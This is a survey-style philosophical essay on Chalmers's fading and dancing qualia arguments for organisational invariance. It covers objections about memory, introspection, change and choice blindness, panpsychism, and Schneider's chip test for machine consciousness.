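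The red traffic light left a trace in your brain, so your brain differs from that of someone who saw only green. The flip leaves no such trace, assuming that colour memory lies inside the swapped part. If it lay outside, SiliBob would see blue and remember red even if he had been connected all along, and step 3 would be doubtful.

Chalmers can accept most of this argument. He also says that the flip produces no new judgement, which is the result he finds absurd. In reply to van Heuveln and colleagues, he says that "experiencing a change" could mean either having experiences that change or noticing that they change. His argument requires a single person whose experiences change but who can't notice the change.

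If CarboBob and SiliBob are the same person at different times, answering no to the Crucial Question helps to explain the absurdity but doesn't remove it. At every moment, Bob's thoughts agree with his experience. After the flip he sees blue, remembers seeing blue, and judges that nothing has changed. The mismatch appears only when we compare his experiences from before and after the flip. An opponent can say that people notice significant changes in their experience only when their memory of the earlier experience is accurate. Everyday evidence doesn't count against this weaker principle, because we wouldn't find out if something altered our colour experiences and our memories of them together.

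### Whether Bob survives the flip

Greenberg (1998), in *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"*, grants that the principle is intelligible and could be true, but denies that either of Chalmers's thought experiments supports it. According to Chalmers, Greenberg objects to the switch much as van Heuveln and colleagues do: because the system exists in two versions, there is no "inner eye" before which the colours could dance. Greenberg allows that each version would feel like the same person as before and say so, but points out that this doesn't make them the same person.

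Chalmers agrees that feeling like the same person isn't enough to show that someone is the same person. He says that after a swap of 75% of the brain, the subject would presumably still feel and report being the same person, even though the original person would be gone. He relies instead on the swap being small. Replacing a small part of the visual cortex seems unlikely to end anyone's existence, and if a tenth of the brain is too much, he is willing to use a twentieth or less.

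This is a strong reply to the suggestion that two people take turns. Someone who loses his visual cortex through injury is still the same person and can report the loss. If Bob is listening to music while he looks at the apple, the flip doesn't change the parts of his brain that process sound. If the flip created a new subject, one subject would hear the beginning of the tune and another would hear the end. If someone flipped the switch every second, no subject would hear more than a second of music at a time.

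An opponent who accepts this also has to explain why one operation creates a new subject and another doesn't. If any change of material did, replacing a single neuron would be enough. She could instead say that a change of material creates a new subject only when it alters experience, but our experiences change all the time without creating a new subject, for instance when we look from a red wall to a blue one.

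These considerations may assume one definition of an individual over another, as van Heuveln and colleagues would say. But the definition on which Bob survives is the one we use for people with injuries and implants, and van Heuveln and colleagues give no reason to abandon it here.

However, keeping the swap small doesn't answer the argument about memory, because a person can survive a change and still be unable to remember what things were like before it. Chalmers's reply makes it plausible that Bob had both experiences but doesn't show that he can compare them.

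### Comparing left with right

Bob would not need memory to compare the two colours if he saw both at once. Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* (2006) describes a case of this kind, though for another purpose. Fred and Twin Fred are physical duplicates. Someone tells each of them that, over the next five minutes, the colour in the right half of his visual field will change several times without his knowing it. This is a lie in Fred's case, and he sees red everywhere throughout, but it is true of Twin Fred, for whom the right half alternates between red and blue.

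| Time | Each man judges | Fred | Twin Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | the colour on the left is the same as itself | true | true |
| 3 minutes | the colour on the left is the same as the colour on the right | true | true, because the right half happens to be red |
| 4 minutes | the colour on the left is the same as the colour on the right | true | false, because the right half is blue |

Hawthorne criticises a theory, held by Chalmers and some others, about how we think of our own experiences. On this theory, when you attend to an experience and form a concept of what it is like, the content of the concept is the phenomenal property itself. Twin Fred's first two judgements would then have the same content, since each identifies red with red. But the first is trivial, while the second is true only by luck.

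Philosophers have long made a similar point about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, yet "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Many conclude that the content of a name can't just be the thing it refers to. Hawthorne argues that anyone who accepts this reasoning about names and thinks Twin Fred is possible should reject the theory about experiences too.

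Chalmers replies that Twin Fred's mind is working in a highly unusual way. He compares Twin Fred to a man who sometimes thinks that 5 + 7 = 12 and sometimes that 5 + 7 = 14, and who can't tell the difference. The man may not be justified in believing either, but it is still possible in principle to know by reasoning alone that 5 + 7 = 12.

None of this counts against the switch argument. Hawthorne says it is far from clear that someone's experience could change radically without his sincere judgements reflecting the change. He also notes that duplicates like Twin Fred may be impossible under the actual laws of nature, and Chalmers's principle concerns only what those laws allow.

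But the case suggests a way to improve the experiment on Bob. The visual cortex on each side of the brain deals with the opposite half of the visual field. Suppose the switch replaces only the left visual cortex, and Bob looks at the middle of a large red wall. If silicon produces blue where neurons produce red, the right half of the wall will look blue to him and the left half red. He will still judge that the wall is the same colour all over. This version requires only that one person sees both halves of the wall, so it doesn't depend on Bob's memory or on whether he is the same person as before the flip.

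An opponent could reply that the colour of each part of the visual field depends on the visual cortex as a whole. Replacing one side might then change the colour of the entire wall or leave all of it red, so Bob would never see two colours at once. This resembles Mogensen's neural holism, on which the material in one area can't affect one part of experience separately from the rest. If the entire wall changed colour, Bob would again have to rely on his memory to compare the two colours. An opponent who thinks that each patch of tissue produces the colour in its own part of the visual field can't give this reply. She has to accept that Bob could stare at a wall that looks half red and half blue to him and sincerely say that it is all one colour.

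## Whether an unnoticed change in experience is absurd

Chalmers's verdict on Joe and Dave depends on the noticing principle, which he limits to rational, attentive beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication". Some critics explain why introspection, by which people examine their own experience, would fail in his cases. Others point to real people who miss large changes or seem badly wrong about what they are experiencing.

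### When the signals stay the same

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) uses a deliberately crude model of introspection. An introspection module in Dave's brain exchanges signals with his visual areas, and his judgements about what he is seeing depend on the signals it receives from them. When the switch replaces the visual areas with silicon, his experience supposedly changes from red to blue. But the silicon sends the module the same signals as before, so Dave judges that he is still seeing red. Schwitzgebel says we should expect introspection to fail in exactly this kind of case.

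Schwitzgebel compares the unnoticed change to a mistake in ordinary vision. In good light, you can reliably tell that a tree fifty feet away is green. Suppose someone replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that converts the red light into green light before it reaches you. You will call the tree green, and nobody would find your mistake surprising. Schwitzgebel also compares the change to stories about a brain in a vat, which receives the same signals it would receive from a normal body in a normal world, and so can't discover that it has neither. In each case, the thing the subject is trying to detect changes, but every signal reaching the subject stays the same.

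Chalmers could object that an experience differs from a tree. A tree can differ from the way it looks because light has to travel from it to the eye. But Dave's experience of the apple is the way the apple looks to him, so there may be no intermediate step at which an error could arise. Van Heuveln and colleagues had a similar worry about the "inner eye", and the module seems rather like another little observer.

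For readers who share this worry, Schwitzgebel has a second version of the model, in which Dave sees red whenever the module itself represents red. Surgeons could then switch his colours back and forth only by swapping the module. The silicon module would affect the rest of the brain just as the neural one did, so Dave would have no concept or memory that let him notice the difference. Schwitzgebel compares this to seeing a shade of maroon, blinking, and seeing a slightly different maroon. You may well miss the change, because your memory for colours isn't that precise. He admits that the change from red to blue is far larger. This makes the comparison weak, because people remember the difference between red and blue well. Dave would miss the change only if the swap also altered his memory of the colour.

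Real introspection is surely more complicated than either model. Schwitzgebel thinks it is up to Chalmers to show that a realistic account would make Dave's mistake surprising. In both models, experience can change while the signals stay the same. Assuming this isn't circular, because Chalmers assumes it too for the sake of his reductio. The models show that someone who denies invariance can explain Dave's mistake without supposing that anything is wrong with Dave's reasoning.

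### People who miss a change

In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, Simons and Levin (1998) replaced one person with another in the middle of a conversation. An experimenter on a university campus asked a pedestrian for directions. While they were talking, two men carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who then continued the conversation. The two experimenters differed in height, clothes and voice, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change. The seven who noticed were all students of about the experimenters' age. Simons and Levin suspected that people look more closely at members of their own social group, so they dressed the experimenters as construction workers and repeated the test on students. This time 4 of 12 noticed.

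Psychologists call this change blindness. Earlier studies had used pictures and films, and Simons and Levin rejected the suggestion that people miss changes only because they are passively watching a flat display.

Schwitzgebel cites such cases against Chalmers, but he notes that they involve large changes in experience only if our experience is fairly rich. A pedestrian who took in little more than that a young man was asking for directions may have had much the same experience before and after the door passed.

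Attention is the other difficulty. Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude that attending to something may not be enough to notice a change in it, since people clearly attend to whoever they are talking to. But a pedestrian can attend to a man without attending to his face or voice, while Dave attends to the colour itself. Simons and other colleagues later ran a version in which the experimenter held a basketball and a passing group took it away. Some pedestrians who hadn't mentioned the change could describe the ball when asked. They had apparently kept the information without comparing it with what they saw next.

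Simons and Ambinder also report that people miss changes whenever something draws their attention away from the flicker, movement or other signal that a visible change normally produces. In the campus experiment, the door hid that signal. Flipping the switch produces no signal to hide, because it has no effect on the rest of Dave's brain. This fits Schwitzgebel's model, in which people notice a change through its effects on them and miss it when those effects are absent.

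Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a related effect, choice blindness, in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants immediately noticed only about 13% of these swaps, or about 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

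Hall, Johansson and others obtained a similar result with jam and tea in a supermarket in 2010. Shoppers tasted two jams and chose one. The researchers secretly swapped the contents, and the shoppers then tasted what they believed was their chosen jam again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

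The jam experiment resembles Dave's case more closely than the door experiment does, because the shoppers were attending to a taste and had tasted the other jam moments before. They could describe the present taste correctly and still be wrong that it was the one they had chosen. Dave is likewise right about how the apple looks now but wrong that it looked the same a moment ago. However, some shoppers may have forgotten which jam they had picked rather than how it tasted, and others may have noticed something odd but been too polite to mention it.

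In the 2005 study, 84% of the participants who noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a swap. This counts against relying on the mere feeling that one would notice a change, though Chalmers's principle covers only significant changes that people attend to.

### People who are wrong about their present experience

Joe's mistake concerns what he is experiencing now, so cases where people miss changes are weak evidence about him. The closest ordinary example is a disagreement Schwitzgebel has studied. Some people say their experience at any moment is full of detail, including background sounds and the feeling of their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel argues that both groups mean the same thing by "experience" and that their experiences probably don't differ this much, so at least one group is radically wrong.

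He suggests how such an error could arise. A refrigerator light is on whenever you open the door to check, so you might think it is always on. Similarly, asking yourself whether you can feel your shoes may produce the feeling, and you may then assume you had it all along. But this error concerns experience outside attention, whereas Joe is also wrong about the red shirts he is staring at and the headache he is complaining about.

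Patients with Anton's syndrome make a more drastic mistake. Damage to the visual areas of the brain has made them blind, but they insist that they can see, and they may describe things that aren't there. Doctors know the condition from individual patients rather than controlled experiments. In 1899, the neurologist Gabriel Anton described a 56-year-old seamstress who was unaware of her blindness but knew very well that she had trouble finding words.

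These patients may not be wrong about their experience. Some may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight, in which case they do have visual experiences and are wrong only about where those experiences come from. If the patients have no visual experience at all, their case is close to one that Mogensen considers, in which Joe has silicon visual areas and sees nothing but claims to see. Mogensen says that Chalmers has to explain why it is so much harder to accept that Joe is possible than that Anton's syndrome exists.

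Block's example is the denial of paralysis. Some patients paralysed on one side say they have raised an arm when it hasn't moved, even if they can see it lying still. Fotopoulou and colleagues argue that these patients are probably not hallucinating a movement. If so, a patient may experience a motionless arm while claiming to move it. Block concedes that in the videos he has watched, nobody asks the patients whether they experience moving the arm. Their mistaken answers about the arm are therefore only indirect evidence that they are also mistaken about their experience.

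Chalmers replies that people who deny their own blindness are not fully rational. Once illness has damaged the way someone forms beliefs, he says, "anything goes", and the person might as well believe he is Napoleon. Joe has no such disorder, and he doesn't make up stories to explain away awkward evidence. Chalmers claims that no rational system with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms could be massively wrong about its experience, so patients with impaired mechanisms are not counterexamples.

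This reply is a little too quick. Anton's seamstress did not believe just anything, since she was right about her difficulty with words. A person can evidently have a severe and narrow failure of self-knowledge while judging other things sensibly. But Block accepts that patients who deny paralysis are somewhat irrational. For instance, they try to walk and fall over. These cases show that beliefs about oneself can be badly wrong, but none is an example of someone whose only fault is a mistake about experience.

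### Whether Joe's introspection is working

Block thinks Joe need not be irrational in this way. He argues that perception is a different kind of process from cognitive processes such as reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and that it uses a different kind of representation. On this view, Joe could reason perfectly well even though his thoughts no longer reflected his experience.

Block supports this separation with evidence about infants between four and eleven months old, who perceive colours but seem to have no concepts of them. Infants who see the same colour repeatedly look at it less and less, then look longer when the colour changes. Block takes this as strong indirect evidence of conscious colour perception. If he is right, a healthy human can have an experience without being able to form a judgement about it. This doesn't refute the noticing principle, which applies only to beings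 with the relevant concepts, such as Joe, who has a full set of colour concepts but applies them wrongly.

According to Mogensen, Block's main objection is that Chalmers assumes part of what he is trying to prove when he says that Joe has no functional pathology. Block considers whether Chalmers could avoid this problem by dropping the word "pathology" and listing the conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception. None of them applies to Joe. Block then asks why the replacement of Joe's neurons shouldn't be on the list.

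We can't decide whether silicon belongs on the list without assuming an answer to whether the change of material affects introspection. Block concludes that we need empirical research on the mechanisms by which experiences produce judgements. But an isomorph would give the same answers in any such study, so it is hard to see how the study alone could settle what Joe is experiencing.

Block illustrates what an opponent could say with a theory he doesn't take seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. If they are right, microtubules play a part whenever an ordinary person correctly reports an experience. Joe has lost many of his microtubules, so something else is partly responsible for his reports. People's reports are reliable when microtubules help to produce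 them, but that is no reason to trust reports produced in another way. Block thinks he can give the same reply using his own vaguer theory, that experience depends on something in our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character.

Block gives the example of texting himself "Just ran out of milk". The message is good evidence that he used to have milk, but it would be misleading if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago with false traces of a past. Block says that nothing in our experience resembles such massive error, but that this doesn't show it is impossible.

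Chalmers had used almost the same example to make the opposite point, that we needn't take every coherent possibility seriously. He is right that we would be foolish to doubt the past just because the evidence for it could be false. But if we learned that someone had just created a world full of false records, we would stop trusting the records in that world. In Joe's case, we know that something unusual has happened, because surgeons have replaced half his brain. Whether this is a reason to distrust him depends on whether experience depends on what the brain is made of.

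Block's objection removes one support for the argument, since "Joe is healthy" adds little to "Joe has the same organisation as Dave". However, the objection doesn't make Joe's mistake any more likely.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

The human cases differ from Dave's in a way that favours Chalmers. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Miguel Ángel Sebastián, one of the two philosophers who proposed the tipping-point reply, points out that the changes people miss in experiments can be noticed. There is no reason to think that someone would still miss the change if asked to attend to the feature that was changing. Dave won't notice anything even if he knows about the switch and concentrates on the apple's colour.

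| Case | Did experience change? | Was the person attending? | What could reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| new conversation partner | probably, though perhaps not much | to the man, but perhaps not to his face | looking for a change |
| swapped photograph or jam | yes, the second look or taste differed from the first | yes, but without expecting a swap | comparing both items again |
| denial of blindness | probably, unless imagery took the place of sight | hard to say | tests of sight, though patients may explain away the results |
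| denial of paralysis | unclear | sometimes, when looking at the arm | a video recording, in at least one case |
| Dave and the switch | yes, by assumption | yes | nothing |

Fotopoulou and colleagues reported the video case in 2009. Their patient stopped denying her paralysis as soon as she watched a recording of herself.

A defender of Chalmers would say that Dave's case is absurd because of the last row. Better attention, further evidence or recovery from illness could in principle correct every human error we have evidence of, so we have no precedent for a mistake that a healthy person could never correct.

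Schwitzgebel answers that Chalmers built the case to have this feature. The definition of an isomorph excludes anything that could reveal the change to Dave. Similarly, if we stipulate that a forged banknote passes every test a shopkeeper could ever perform, then no shopkeeper will detect it, but the stipulation doesn't show whether such a forgery could exist.

So an opponent doesn't have to explain separately why Dave's mistake is permanent, because this follows from two things she has already accepted, that his experience changes and that his functioning doesn't. Chalmers builds this result into the case, but this is fair, because anyone who thinks that isomorphs can differ in experience has to allow that experience can change without any effect on thought.

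The remaining question is how far our evidence for the noticing principle extends. We check people's judgements about their experience against what is in front of them, what they can tell apart and what they say later. These checks can only catch changes that make some difference to functioning. The evidence therefore fits two principles equally well:

- People can notice any significant change in their experience if they are rational and attentive.
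- People can notice any significant change in their experience that also changes how they function, if they are rational and attentive.

Chalmers needs the first claim, which is simpler and lets us dismiss the worry that our own colours are constantly changing. Observation supports only the second, which is compatible with dancing qualia. An opponent who adopts the second claim has to accept a limit on self-knowledge that she could never discover through introspection. That result is unwelcome, but calling it absurd seems too strong.

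Chalmers has become less confident in the switching argument. According to *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, research on change blindness led him to concede in 2010 that it is "something less than a reductio". This helps to explain the change of ranking that Mogensen mentions. Chalmers also said in a conference discussion that the switch requires only momentary errors, whereas Joe's are huge and continuous, and that the massive switching at that moment could explain the momentary ones.

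The first part of this explanation is puzzling. The switching doesn't disturb any processing outside the circuit, so it can't distract Dave the way a passing door distracts a pedestrian. The contrast with Joe is more convincing, because nobody in the door or jam experiments was wrong about an experience while attending to it. Sebastián replies that we can turn a momentary error into a lasting one by leaving the switch in its new position. If the new circuit produces no pain, the subject will go on believing she has a terrible headache when she has none. Leaving the switch there achieves less with colours, because Dave could continue to see blue without being wrong about how the apple looks now.

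### Panpsychism

Sebastián also uses the noticing principle to argue that the case for organisational invariance conflicts with the case for panpsychism, the view that mind exists throughout the universe at the most basic level. Chalmers is sympathetic to both views. Sebastián discusses a mild form of panpsychism in which fundamental particles needn't be conscious, but have an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness when they combine in the right way. Physics doesn't rule this out, because it describes how particles behave, not what they are like in themselves.

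One motive for panpsychism comes from the zombie argument. We can conceive of a zombie world, which matches ours in everything physics describes but contains no experience. If such a world is possible, experience seems to be something beyond the physical. Panpsychists can answer that the particles in the zombie world behave like ours but have a different inner nature, so that world isn't a complete physical copy of ours and its possibility doesn't refute materialism.

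Sebastián first asks what would happen to a woman with a headache if surgeons replaced her neurons with functional equivalents that had a very different internal structure, such as vacuum-tube circuits. If her experience ended or changed, organisational invariance would be false. If it stayed exactly the same, the inner nature of the particles would seem not to influence her experience, since the new parts contain different numbers of particles in different arrangements.

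A panpsychist could say that the particles' inner nature makes experience possible and that organisation determines what kind of experience it is. Sebastián objects that we could then conceive of a world with the same particles, inner nature included, in which people had different experiences from ours. The original problem would return in a new form. This objection is effective against people who became panpsychists to answer the zombie argument, but less so against those with other reasons for their view.

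His other argument uses a "semi-zombie" world with two kinds of particle. They behave identically, so no physicist could tell them apart, but only one kind gives rise to experience. Marta's brain consists entirely of that kind, and she has a terrible headache. Surgeons build a copy of the circuit responsible for her pain out of the other kind of particle and install a switch between the two circuits. When they switch from the original to the copy, her pain stops completely, but she notices no difference, however hard she concentrates.

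Marta's case is more extreme than Dave's, because her two circuits are the same in every respect that physics can describe. Anyone who rejects dancing qualia as absurd should find this absurd too, and Sebastián thinks they should then reject panpsychism, which allows it. But someone who accepts panpsychism can't tell whether we live in a world like Marta's. Before her operation, Marta had all the evidence we have that people notice changes in their experience. If that evidence justifies us in ruling out dancing qualia, it also justified her, and she would have been wrong.

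Sebastián considers the objection that Chalmers claims only that such cases are implausible in the actual world, so merely possible worlds don't matter. He replies that how much evidence we need depends on what is at issue. A clock that shows ten o'clock is good enough evidence of the time if you are meeting a friend, but before a very important appointment you may need to check that it hasn't stopped. In a debate about panpsychism, he argues, the semi-zombie world is like the stopped clock, and we have no way to check.

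This sets a high standard for evidence. A panpsychist could reply that a world with one kind of fundamental particle is simpler than one with two kinds that nobody could ever distinguish, and that this is reason enough to think we live in the simpler world. Chalmers argues from plausibility throughout, so he could accept such a reply. Sebastián allows that panpsychism and organisational invariance might both be true, but he claims that someone who accepts panpsychism because of the zombie argument can no longer use the cases of Joe and Dave as reasons to believe in invariance.

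## Carrying out the swap in a living brain

The philosopher Susan Schneider wants surgeons to carry out something like the swap Chalmers imagined. Her reason is that if companies someday sell chips to replace ageing brain tissue, customers will want to know whether they will still experience anything afterwards. The answer would also bear on whether machines made of the same chips could be conscious.

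### The chip test

Schneider (2016) explained her chip test in a statement on Schwitzgebel's blog. In the test, you are awake during brain surgery in 2045. The surgeons use a microchip to replace a part of your brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness, and you say whether you have lost any experience, such as part of your visual field. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2021) describes a fuller version from her later book. The surgeons stop if you notice and report a loss, and otherwise go on to the next part. The chips pass completely if the surgeons replace your whole brain and you never detect a loss.

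Schneider thinks you would probably notice if part of your visual field disappeared. One failure would prove little, because the engineers might have designed the chip badly. But if they tried for years without success, she says, perhaps we should conclude that the material cannot give rise to consciousness. If the chips work, the material is suitable in principle, but a machine made of it might still not be conscious, because it might lack the right organisation.

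Udell and Schwitzgebel report two reasons she gives for doubting that silicon could support consciousness. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal for life, so they might matter for consciousness too. People also do some complicated things without consciousness, such as working out the shapes of objects from the light that reaches their eyes, so a chip might process information very well and experience nothing.

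A reader of Schneider's statement pointed out that a failed test might mislead us about the material, because the chip could have experiences of its own that the patient can't detect. Schwitzgebel agreed, but thought the objection might not defeat her purpose, since a successful test would still count in the material's favour.

### Whether a chip can do a neuron's work

Schneider says it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will be functional isomorphs of the tissue they replace. They may be faster than neurons, or crude copies of them. Her patients therefore differ from Joe and Dave, whose chips do exactly what their neurons did.

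Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives reasons to doubt that such exact chips could exist. Replacement stories usually treat a neuron as a device that receives signals and either fires or doesn't. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel lists some of the details Cao thinks this leaves out:

- The timing of signals depends on the lengths of a neuron's branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects.
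- A neuron's membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals in different ways.
- Nitric oxide, a gas, passes straight through cell membranes and acts on structures inside the cell, so a chip that detected signals only at the surface would miss it.
- The blood carries chemicals that affect neurons, and so do the glial cells around them.
- Many changes build up inside a neuron without making it fire at the time.

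The last point makes copying much harder. A neuron that changes internally today may respond differently to the same signal tomorrow, so Cao counts internal changes among a neuron's outputs. A chip that matched its neuron perfectly for a tenth of a second could still be a poor replacement over a week, because it might not learn as the neuron would have.

Cao's more general claim is that evolution has made the brain's metabolism and its information processing inseparable. For example, ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal in the brain. An engineer therefore can't copy the brain's signalling while ignoring its energy supply.

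One could try to simulate all this chemistry on a chip. But Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. She argues that the laws of nature may rule out doing all the required computation in the time and space available. Exact silicon neurons would then be nomologically impossible, even if a computer with unlimited time could calculate everything a neuron does.

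She illustrates the idea with colour. Being greyish pink is not one of the brain's functions, but a green duplicate of a brain is probably impossible, because no set of materials that looks green is likely to be able to do everything a brain does. Similarly, someone can argue that only cells can perform the brain's functions without claiming that being made of cells is itself a function.

Schwitzgebel finds this persuasive and concludes that matching everything a neuron does probably requires another biological neuron. He cites later work by Godfrey-Smith in support. Cao is more hopeful about reproducing narrow abilities, because they depend on fewer properties of the brain. She says artificial neural networks have had striking successes with them.

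### Life as a condition for experience

Cao argues that biology is needed to do what brains do. Other writers argue that a system must be alive to have experiences. According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Anil Seth hold that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually make their own parts and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2016 that metabolism is crucial. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) says that a conscious subject must have a living, metabolising body. It describes the belief that minds don't depend on a particular material as a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, not a scientific fact.

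These views could conflict with Chalmers's principle in a way that Cao's argument does not. Organisation, as Chalmers defines it, doesn't include whether a system makes its own components. So if a factory-made brain could have the same organisation as a living one, someone who thinks experience requires self-production would have to say that the two differ in experience.

Schwitzgebel objects that defenders of autopoiesis have not given a sustained explanation of why a system that doesn't produce itself couldn't be conscious. He also thinks a machine might satisfy a minimal definition of autopoiesis. A solar-powered robot could look for energy, discard defective parts, build new ones from local materials and copy itself, though it would not constantly renew its chemistry as a cell does. He makes the same two objections to Godfrey-Smith's suggestion about metabolism.

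### What the principle would be worth

Chalmers anticipated the objection that silicon might not be able to do even what a single neuron does. He replied that facts about silicon would then be irrelevant to his principle of organisational invariance, which concerns only systems with the same functional organisation. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle.

The reply protects the principle but may leave it with few implications. Suppose that only brains made of neurons and glia can have the organisation of a human brain. Then the principle implies that two such brains with the same organisation have the same experiences, which would still rule out inverted qualia between two people whose brains work in exactly the same way. But the principle would no longer imply anything about chips, and Searle could accept it, as could almost anyone else who thinks that experience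 depends on biology.

Chalmers also argued that a merely technical obstacle, such as a lack of room for the chips, would not affect the point of the thought experiment. He thought that gradual replacement would surely be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary to accept invariance for those systems and reject it for others. This argument works if the possible replacements include some that differ from neurons in the way that is supposed to matter. If surgeons could only exchange one kind of living cell for another, a biological theorist would have a good reason to accept invariance in those cases but not for chips.

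A less exact copy might be enough for practical purposes. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who says that living systems keep functioning in much the same way despite constant disturbances, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while air moves through it. If the pattern that matters is larger than a single cell, a chip might reproduce it without reproducing the cell. Cao doubts that such patterns could exist in other materials, though she sees why scientists would want to find them.

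A patient with such a chip would be an isomorph only if the chip preserved everything she was disposed to do. If it did so only roughly, her judgements might change after the operation, and the argument about Joe would not strictly apply to her.

Schwitzgebel has another answer to Cao, which he calls Copernican because it assumes that Earth is not special. The observable universe contains between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> stars, and it would be surprising if conscious beings had evolved around only one of them, or if all such beings shared the fine details of our neurons. So consciousness probably doesn't require those details. He admits that this doesn't show silicon chips could support consciousness, since evolution might always produce biologies with some crucial feature that chips lack. The argument doesn't support organisational invariance either. An alien with a very different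 nervous system is not our isomorph, so if it were conscious, that would show only that more than one kind of organisation can support consciousness.

Today's neural prostheses are much simpler than the chips in these arguments. In 1995, Chalmers pointed to artificial arms and legs and expected artificial eyes in the foreseeable future. Cochlear implants now do some of the work of damaged inner-ear cells by stimulating the auditory nerve, and retinal implants stimulate surviving cells in the eye. In both cases, living neurons do the rest of the processing. Implants that let paralysed people move a cursor read signals from the cortex but leave it in place. None of these devices replaces the part of the brain on which the experience of red is supposed to depend.

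### What the patient's report would show

People with cochlear implants often say that voices sound strange at first. Schneider's test relies on reports of this kind. But the implant sends the nerve a much coarser signal than a healthy ear does, so these reports don't show that electronic parts are bad at supporting experience. Her test has the same problem, because what the patient says depends on the signals the chip sends to the rest of the brain.

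| The chip's signals | The patient's experience | What the patient reports |
|---|---|---|
| same as the tissue's | unchanged | no change |
| same as the tissue's | partly lost | no change |
| different | unchanged | perhaps a change |
| different | partly lost | perhaps a change |

The first two rows explain why Chalmers saw no point in trying his switch. If the patient reports a loss, the chip must be sending different signals from the tissue it replaced. Years of failure might therefore show that engineers can't make silicon do what the tissue does, which is close to what Cao expects. Those failures would not show that silicon fails to support experience when it functions as the tissue did.

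The test would be more informative if experience affected how neurons fire. Engineers might then copy every physical mechanism they knew about and still find that the chip behaved differently from the neuron, because the experience was missing. Chalmers's cases rule this out because he assumes that the chip has the same effects as the neuron.

Schneider considers the possibility of a "sham qualia chip", which would falsely convince a patient that she was still conscious of something. She thinks systematically fooling someone about her visual experience would take a great deal of extra engineering, so scientists would probably try to make a genuine replacement first, and would know if they had made a sham chip instead.

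Schwitzgebel doubted that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. He and Udell later set deliberate deception aside, because an honest engineer could produce the same result by accident. Their example is a chip that replaces the brain region responsible for thirst. As in Schwitzgebel's model of introspection, the chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals that region did, so the patient concludes that she still feels thirsty. If silicon can't support experience, she is wrong.

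### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel turn this into a general objection, which they call the audience problem. They label the patient before surgery r<sub>0</sub>, the patient with a fully silicon brain r<sub>n</sub>, and the people in between r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and so on.

Everyone expects r<sub>n</sub> to say "Yes, I'm conscious." Anyone who would believe that report does not need the chip test, because surgeons could replace the whole brain at once and ask. The test is for people who suspect that a silicon brain could copy human behaviour well enough to say this without having any experience. But the person just before r<sub>n</sub> has almost the same brain and says the same thing, so they should doubt her report too. The test gives them no reason to start trusting the reports at any earlier point in the series.

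Replacing the brain slowly doesn't resolve the sceptic's doubt, whether or not she thinks introspection can go wrong. If she thinks it can, r<sub>n</sub> may be introspecting and getting the wrong answer, and the people in between may be making the same mistake. If she thinks genuine introspection is always right, she will say that r<sub>n</sub> is not really introspecting. She then has to ask whether the people in between are introspecting or doing whatever r<sub>n</sub> does instead. Udell and Schwitzgebel remark that it is sometimes easier to fall into an error gradually.

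Schneider is willing to trust a person's judgement after a single small replacement, since neither intelligence nor consciousness is likely to vanish with one small part. Each chip must therefore be smaller than any region that a theory treats as the crucial basis of consciousness. But if the vividness of a patient's experience fell evenly from 1 to 0 over a thousand chips, each chip would reduce it by only 0.001, and she could easily miss that change even if her introspection worked perfectly. She could compare her experience with what she remembers from two hundred chips earlier, but the test would then depend on her memory, which the chips may also have altered.

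Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that their worry would be less serious if any loss were sure to happen early, while the patient still had a mostly natural brain. They see no good reason to assume this, and even an early loss might be one that introspection misses.

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to Joe. He picks two people in the middle of the series, I and J, whose brains differ only slightly. If Robot has no experience, J presumably has none either, while person I may have a little. Someone who distrusts Robot's reports should also distrust J's, and then has no clear reason to be confident about I's. We could extend our trust in ordinary people along the series towards Robot, or extend our doubt about Robot back towards ordinary people. Schwitzgebel thinks the situation is symmetrical, so neither choice is clearly better.

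Chalmers has a better reply to the sceptic than Schneider does. The sceptic distrusts Robot's reports because Robot may have no experience to report. Joe is conscious by hypothesis, so that reason doesn't apply to him. Chalmers also doesn't treat Joe's reports as evidence of what Joe experiences, since he supposes from the start that they are false. Schneider has to use her patients' reports as evidence, and she doesn't know beforehand which patients are conscious.

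The reply doesn't fully answer Schwitzgebel, because Joe may be conscious enough to be wrong about something and still lack reliable access to the parts of his experience that silicon has affected. Whether that is too strange to believe depends again on the noticing principle.

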